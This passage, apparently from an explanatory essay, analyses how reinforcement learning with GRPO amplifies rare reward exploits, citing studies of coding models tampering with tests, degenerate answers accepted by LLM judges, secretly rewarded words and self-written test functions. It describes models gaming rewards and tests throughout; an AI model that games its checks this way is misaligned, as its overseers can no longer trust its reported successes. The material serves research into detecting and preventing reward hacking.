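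The same rule applies to failed trips. The robot's earlier trip to the open cabinet, which ended without a button press, had a weight of $-35$, which becomes an advantage of $-2.5$. A robot that presses the button one time in a hundred after opening the door makes about 99 failed trips for every success. If each trip falls in a group of otherwise normal shifts, leaving the station receives 99 advantages of $-2.5$ and one of $+2.5$.

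Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) show in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* that, for rewards of 0 or 1, normalization keeps the average update proportional to $\nabla P$. It multiplies the update by a factor between $2(G-1)/G$ and $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the group size. With eight attempts, the factor is between 1.75 and about 2.6. The strong update from a group with a success partly makes up for the groups without one, but it can't make a rare sequence as influential as a common one.

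Rescaling the whole update, as the standard optimizer Adam does, doesn't help either. *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* (2023) points out that tasks whose rewards hardly vary still contribute very little compared with the other tasks in the batch.

Clipping also limits how much a single success can change the policy. If each action's probability can rise by a factor of about 1.2 in one update, a five-step sequence can become $1.2^5$, or about 2.5, times as likely. The robot's chance of a break-in would rise from one in ten billion to one in four billion. If every later success had the same effect and nothing reversed it, the waits between successes would shrink quickly, and the robot would need only about 1.7 times as many attempts for break-ins to become common as it needed for the first one. If each success made the sequence only 1% more likely, it would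 need about 100 times as many attempts as for the first break-in.

### What happens between successes

Other rewards continue to change the policy while the agent waits for its next success. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, calculate how often a group of $N$ attempts produces an update without including a particular rare success. If the rare success has probability $\tau$ and success of any kind has probability $\mu$, the chance is

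$$(1-\tau)^N - (\mu-\tau)^N - (1-\mu)^N$$

Suppose a coding model solves a problem honestly half the time and tampers with the tests once in 1,000 attempts. With groups of eight attempts, about 98% of groups contain no tampering but still change the policy. These updates make the honest solutions more likely and reduce the total probability of other responses.

Plyusov and colleagues simulated this with 128,000 possible answers, of which 10,000 were correct. The total probability of a correct answer rose at every group size. At intermediate sizes, however, most of the gain went to correct answers the policy had already sampled, and many other correct answers became less likely. Small groups often produced no update, and very large ones included the rare answers. The algorithm treats a rare exploit the same way as a rare correct answer, because it uses only the reward and both earn it.

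If every attempt in a group fails, GRPO doesn't change the policy. Zhang and colleagues trained a small model that failed every attempt in 98% of groups, and its success rate after ordinary training was 0.0%. When they also taught it to predict its own mistakes, using failed attempts and the reference answers, it reached 60.6% with the same number of rollouts. So a model can learn from failures if the training method uses more than the reward, although the extra information here was about the intended task.

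Many developers discard groups in which every attempt gets the same reward, then sample new groups to replace them. Unlike Microsoft AI's stricter filter, this can increase a rare exploit's effect on the policy. If every attempt fails in 98% of groups, the algorithm samples about 50 groups for each one it keeps. A group whose only reward came from tampering then makes up a much larger share of the update.

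*Rate or Fate?* (2026) gives an equation for how a behaviour's probability changes under GRPO when there are only two kinds of response. For a rewarded behaviour with probability $p$, it is

$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\,[p(1-p)]^2\,\Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference in average advantage between the rewarded behaviour and the other. Growth depends on the square of $p$ because a rare behaviour is at a double disadvantage. The policy samples it less often, and the same change in its logit raises its probability by less. If $\Delta$ stays roughly constant while $p$ is small, the time until the behaviour becomes common is proportional to $1/p$, so a behaviour that starts half as often takes twice as long.

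Mroueh (2025) proves a related result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*. Under repeated GRPO updates with a penalty for moving away from a reference model, the probability of success converges to a level above that of the reference model. Both results treat an update as an average over many samples, so they apply better to an exploit that the model samples regularly than to one it samples once in a whole run.

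### How many successes the judge experiments needed

In their experiment with language models as judges of mathematics answers, Lyu and colleagues tested how often an exploit has to earn a reward before a policy learns it. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and looked for 14 kinds of degenerate answer, including the lone opening brace and a bare claim that the answer is correct. For each one they calculated the exposure before training:

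$$x = N\,\hat p\,f$$

Here $N$ is the number of responses per step, 256, $\hat p$ is the share of the starting model's responses that use the exploit, and $f$ is the share of those exploit responses that the judge accepts. The estimate of $\hat p$ comes from 4,000 responses, and the estimate of $f$ comes from 471 problems.

Exposure would have been below 0.03 even if a judge had accepted every degenerate answer the original model gave, so the researchers put each exploit into 0.3%, 1.2% or 4.0% of the examples for a short round of fine-tuning. They rotated these shares across three starting models so that every exploit appeared at every level. This changed how often the model produced an exploit without changing how readily a judge accepted it.

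The 36 main runs covered seven judges, and each run lasted 300 steps. An exploit counted as having taken hold when its rate in the evaluation outputs had risen by at least five percentage points in two evaluations in a row. This happened in 12 runs, and in all 12 the first exploit to take hold was the one with the highest exposure. It was the one the judge accepted most often in only six of these runs, and the one the model produced most often in only two.

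No exploit with an exposure below 1.92 took hold in the main runs. Above that level, onset came sooner as exposure rose, roughly in proportion to one over exposure. The researchers fitted the line

$$\log t = 5.64 - 1.03\log x$$

where $t$ is the step at which the first exploit took hold. At an exposure of 2, this gives about 140 steps, and at 5 it gives about 54. Each exploit had earned between 234 and 804 rewards before it took hold. The control run without the added examples had produced only five degenerate answers in total.

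These results are consistent with time being proportional to $1/p$. They also show that a few rewards are far from enough under these settings. An exposure of 1.92 is not a universal minimum. The fitted line predicts that an exploit with an exposure of about 0.94 could take hold by step 300. Ten exploits stayed rare on hard problems despite exposures above 1.92, and nine of them had lost to an exploit with a higher exposure in the same run.

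In later runs, one exploit could also replace another. The researchers trained six more models on fine-tuning examples that contained only two exploits, which made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples. The exploit with the higher exposure again took hold first every time. In three of these runs, the other exploit took hold 10, 20 and 130 steps later and had replaced the first by step 300. Its starting exposure was only 0.89 to 1.46, but the judge accepted it more often, which mattered more once the first exploit had filled most groups.

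In seven of 12 matched pairs of runs, an exploit also took hold on hard problems but not on easy ones, and the reverse never happened. On easy problems, even exposures as high as 9.4 had no effect. Most honest answers to easy problems earn a reward, so an accepted exploit isn't much better than average. Its advantage was about 2.6 times smaller than on hard problems.

### Whether an exploit can be too rare

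Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) reaches a different conclusion about rare exploits: "Rare hacks aren't impossible, just slow." The company trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for including a particular word, so the model could hack the reward without tampering with it. Each training run used a different word and lasted 100 steps, with 128 responses per step.

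| Word | Share of stories before training | Equivalent count out of 640 | Expected uses per step at the start | Steps until half the stories used it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 1 | 0.2 | More than 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 2 | 0.4 | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 3 | 0.6 | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 10 | 2 | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 50 | 10 | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 535 | 107 | 0 |

"Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories by step 100, and its share was still rising. Its initial exposure was only 0.2 expected uses per step, about a tenth of Lyu and colleagues' 1.92. Their fitted line would have predicted onset after about 1,500 steps.

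Several differences could explain the faster learning. Prime Intellect used a learning rate of 0.0001, a hundred times that of Lyu and colleagues. The exploit was one word that its model could use in every story, whereas Lyu and colleagues' model saw many different problems. Prime Intellect's model could also add the word to a good story without losing the reward for the rest, while the degenerate answers in the other study replaced the mathematics and so competed directly with correct solutions.

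The starting rates may also be less certain than they appear in the table. Each one matches a whole number of stories out of 640, so the rate for "Tuesday" may come from a single story. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.004% to 0.9%. Comparing the three rarest words therefore gives little evidence about how the time to learn an exploit depends on its starting rate.

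Prime Intellect argues that training can amplify any exploit with a nonzero probability. The experiment supports this for an exploit that appears about once in 640 responses, but a five-step break-in with a one in ten billion chance per response is more than ten million times rarer. The model would almost certainly not produce it in this run's 12,800 responses.

The company also tested how the visible task affects how soon an exploit takes hold. It asked the model for short texts that had to meet up to nine requirements and secretly rewarded the word "silver". When a text had to meet every requirement to earn any visible reward, the model almost never earned it, and "silver" appeared in half the responses after 38 steps. When only the easiest requirement counted, nearly every response earned the visible reward, and "silver" took 47 steps to reach half the responses. With partial credit for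 seven requirements, the model could keep improving at the task, and "silver" took 77 steps to reach that level. Banning the letter "v" made the exploit take hold sooner, even though "silver" contains that letter, because the ban made the visible reward harder to improve.

### Why the starting rate doesn't settle the timing

In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) studied onset over 325 training runs on LeetCode problems. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half the rollouts contained an exploit. Most runs used the loophole from Wong, Engels and Nanda's experiment, in which the model can write its own `run_tests()` function. In the others, the model could pass by hard-coding the example answers shown in the prompt.

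The starting rate alone did not determine onset. In one comparison, the model that exploited the loophole more often before training took longer to reach 50%. Onset also varied between runs with the same settings, which is expected if onset depends on when a few early successes happen to occur.

Onset came earlier with more rollouts per problem. The researchers varied the number from 16 to 64, which quadruples the chances to sample a rare exploit. By Zhang and colleagues' formula, the average push towards a very rare success grows with $\sqrt{G-1}$, where $G$ is the number of rollouts per problem, so it roughly doubles. Each success contributes about half as much to the update, which averages over more attempts, but successes come four times as often.

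The learning rate also made a large difference. Exploits often became dominant at the usual rate of 0.00007, but at 0.00003 the models seem not to have reached the 50% mark before training ended. The researchers assign the final step as the onset for runs that never reach that mark, and the predicted and observed onsets at the lower rate were identical.

The SimHack simulator tracks the probabilities of honest success, exploitation and other behaviour for each problem. It samples rollouts from these probabilities, then updates them using effects learned from a few real runs. A success on one problem can raise the probability of exploitation on others. With ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model as examples, SimHack predicted the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model with an average error of 11.3%. Using five real runs of the larger model to predict five others gave an error of 23.5%.

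The order of the problems affected the timing of onset. Starting with easy problems tended to make onset earlier, perhaps because the hard ones were then concentrated late in training, when exploits faced less competition from correct answers. The researchers used the simulator to choose four other orders, and in real training these delayed onset by 96.6% on average compared with four ordinary orders. The same starting model, problems and loophole can therefore lead to very different outcomes within a fixed number of steps.

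### What a model learns before exploits become common

A model's chance of tampering may change before there are enough successes to show up in its overall behaviour. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for signs of this while training Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems. The tests that determined the reward had three loopholes, so the researchers used a complete set of tests to check which solutions really worked. They call what the model learns PRIME, after the paper's title.

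At intervals during training, the researchers gave the model a fixed set of solutions and asked whether each was correct, whether the tests would accept it, and how it might exploit the tests. Two other language models scored the answers. The model passed the researchers' threshold for judging correctness at about step 27, for predicting test results at about step 47, and for explaining exploits at about step 103. The share of rollouts in which the model exploited the tests did not stay above 25% until about step 164.

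The answers helped predict how often the model would exploit later. Among checkpoints with an exploit rate below 5%, those with low scores averaged 5% twenty steps later, while those with high scores averaged 37%. A low exploit rate can therefore be a poor guide to how close a model is to onset.

The model may not have understood the exploits before it earned reward from them. In one example, at step 40, the model returned an object that counts as equal to everything and treated this as a correct solution in its reasoning. By step 140, it wrote that the same trick didn't solve the problem but would pass the tests. Early successes may have taught the model to reason about exploits. The example also shows that a model can produce its first successful exploit by misunderstanding the task, without planning to cheat.

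Once a model has learned an exploit, it may need far fewer successes to learn it again. At about step 180, the researchers switched one copy of the model to a reward based on the complete tests. Exploitation fell from 40% to 3%, but the model's answers about exploits hardly changed. When the researchers brought back the faulty tests 80 steps later, exploitation returned to 25% within 22 steps, whereas it had taken 164 steps to reach that level the first time.

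### An estimate for longer sequences

These experiments suggest a correction to the earlier formula for how long a sequence a run can reach. That formula asked for one expected success. A better requirement is $S$ expected successes, counted at the starting rate, before the exploit becomes common. If each of $k$ steps has probability $q$, the longest sequence that a run of $N$ episodes should learn is

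$$k = \frac{\ln(N/S)}{\ln(1/q)}$$

$S$ is about 280 on Lyu and colleagues' fitted line and between 18 and 36 for Prime Intellect's four rarest words. At its starting rate, Wong and colleagues' model would have made about 20 attempts before cheating became dominant. The next table uses DeepSeek-R1-Zero's 5.3 million rollouts.

| Expected successes needed | $q = 0.01$ | $q = 0.1$ | $q = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
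| 1 | 3.4 steps | 6.7 steps | 22.3 steps |
| 20 | 2.7 steps | 5.4 steps | 18.0 steps |
| 280 | 2.1 steps | 4.3 steps | 14.2 steps |

The correction shortens the sequence by about one step at $q = 0.01$ and by four to eight steps at $q = 0.5$. It can also reverse a prediction. The robot with three deviations on its ten-step route had a 94% chance of breaking in at least once over this many shifts. But its expected number of break-ins is only about 2.8, so by this estimate it would probably tamper at least once but not learn to tamper.

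The language model that tampers as part of a plan once in 82,000 rollouts is a closer case. It would succeed about 65 times in a run of this size, enough if $S$ is 20 but too few if $S$ is 280. But DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training had 10,400 steps, so these successes would be about 160 steps apart. By comparison, "Tuesday" started at one use every five steps, and Lyu and colleagues' successful exploits earned several rewards in a single step.

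A simple model shows how much the spacing could matter. Suppose each success makes the exploit about $1/S$ more likely, while the rest of training halves its probability every $h$ steps. The exploit then grows on average only if its exposure $x$ satisfies

$$x > \frac{0.69\,S}{h}$$

The planning model's exposure is about 0.006. With $S = 20$, the exploit spreads only if the rest of training takes more than about 2,200 steps to halve the exploit's probability. With $S = 280$, the halving would have to take more than about 31,000 steps, three times the length of the whole run.
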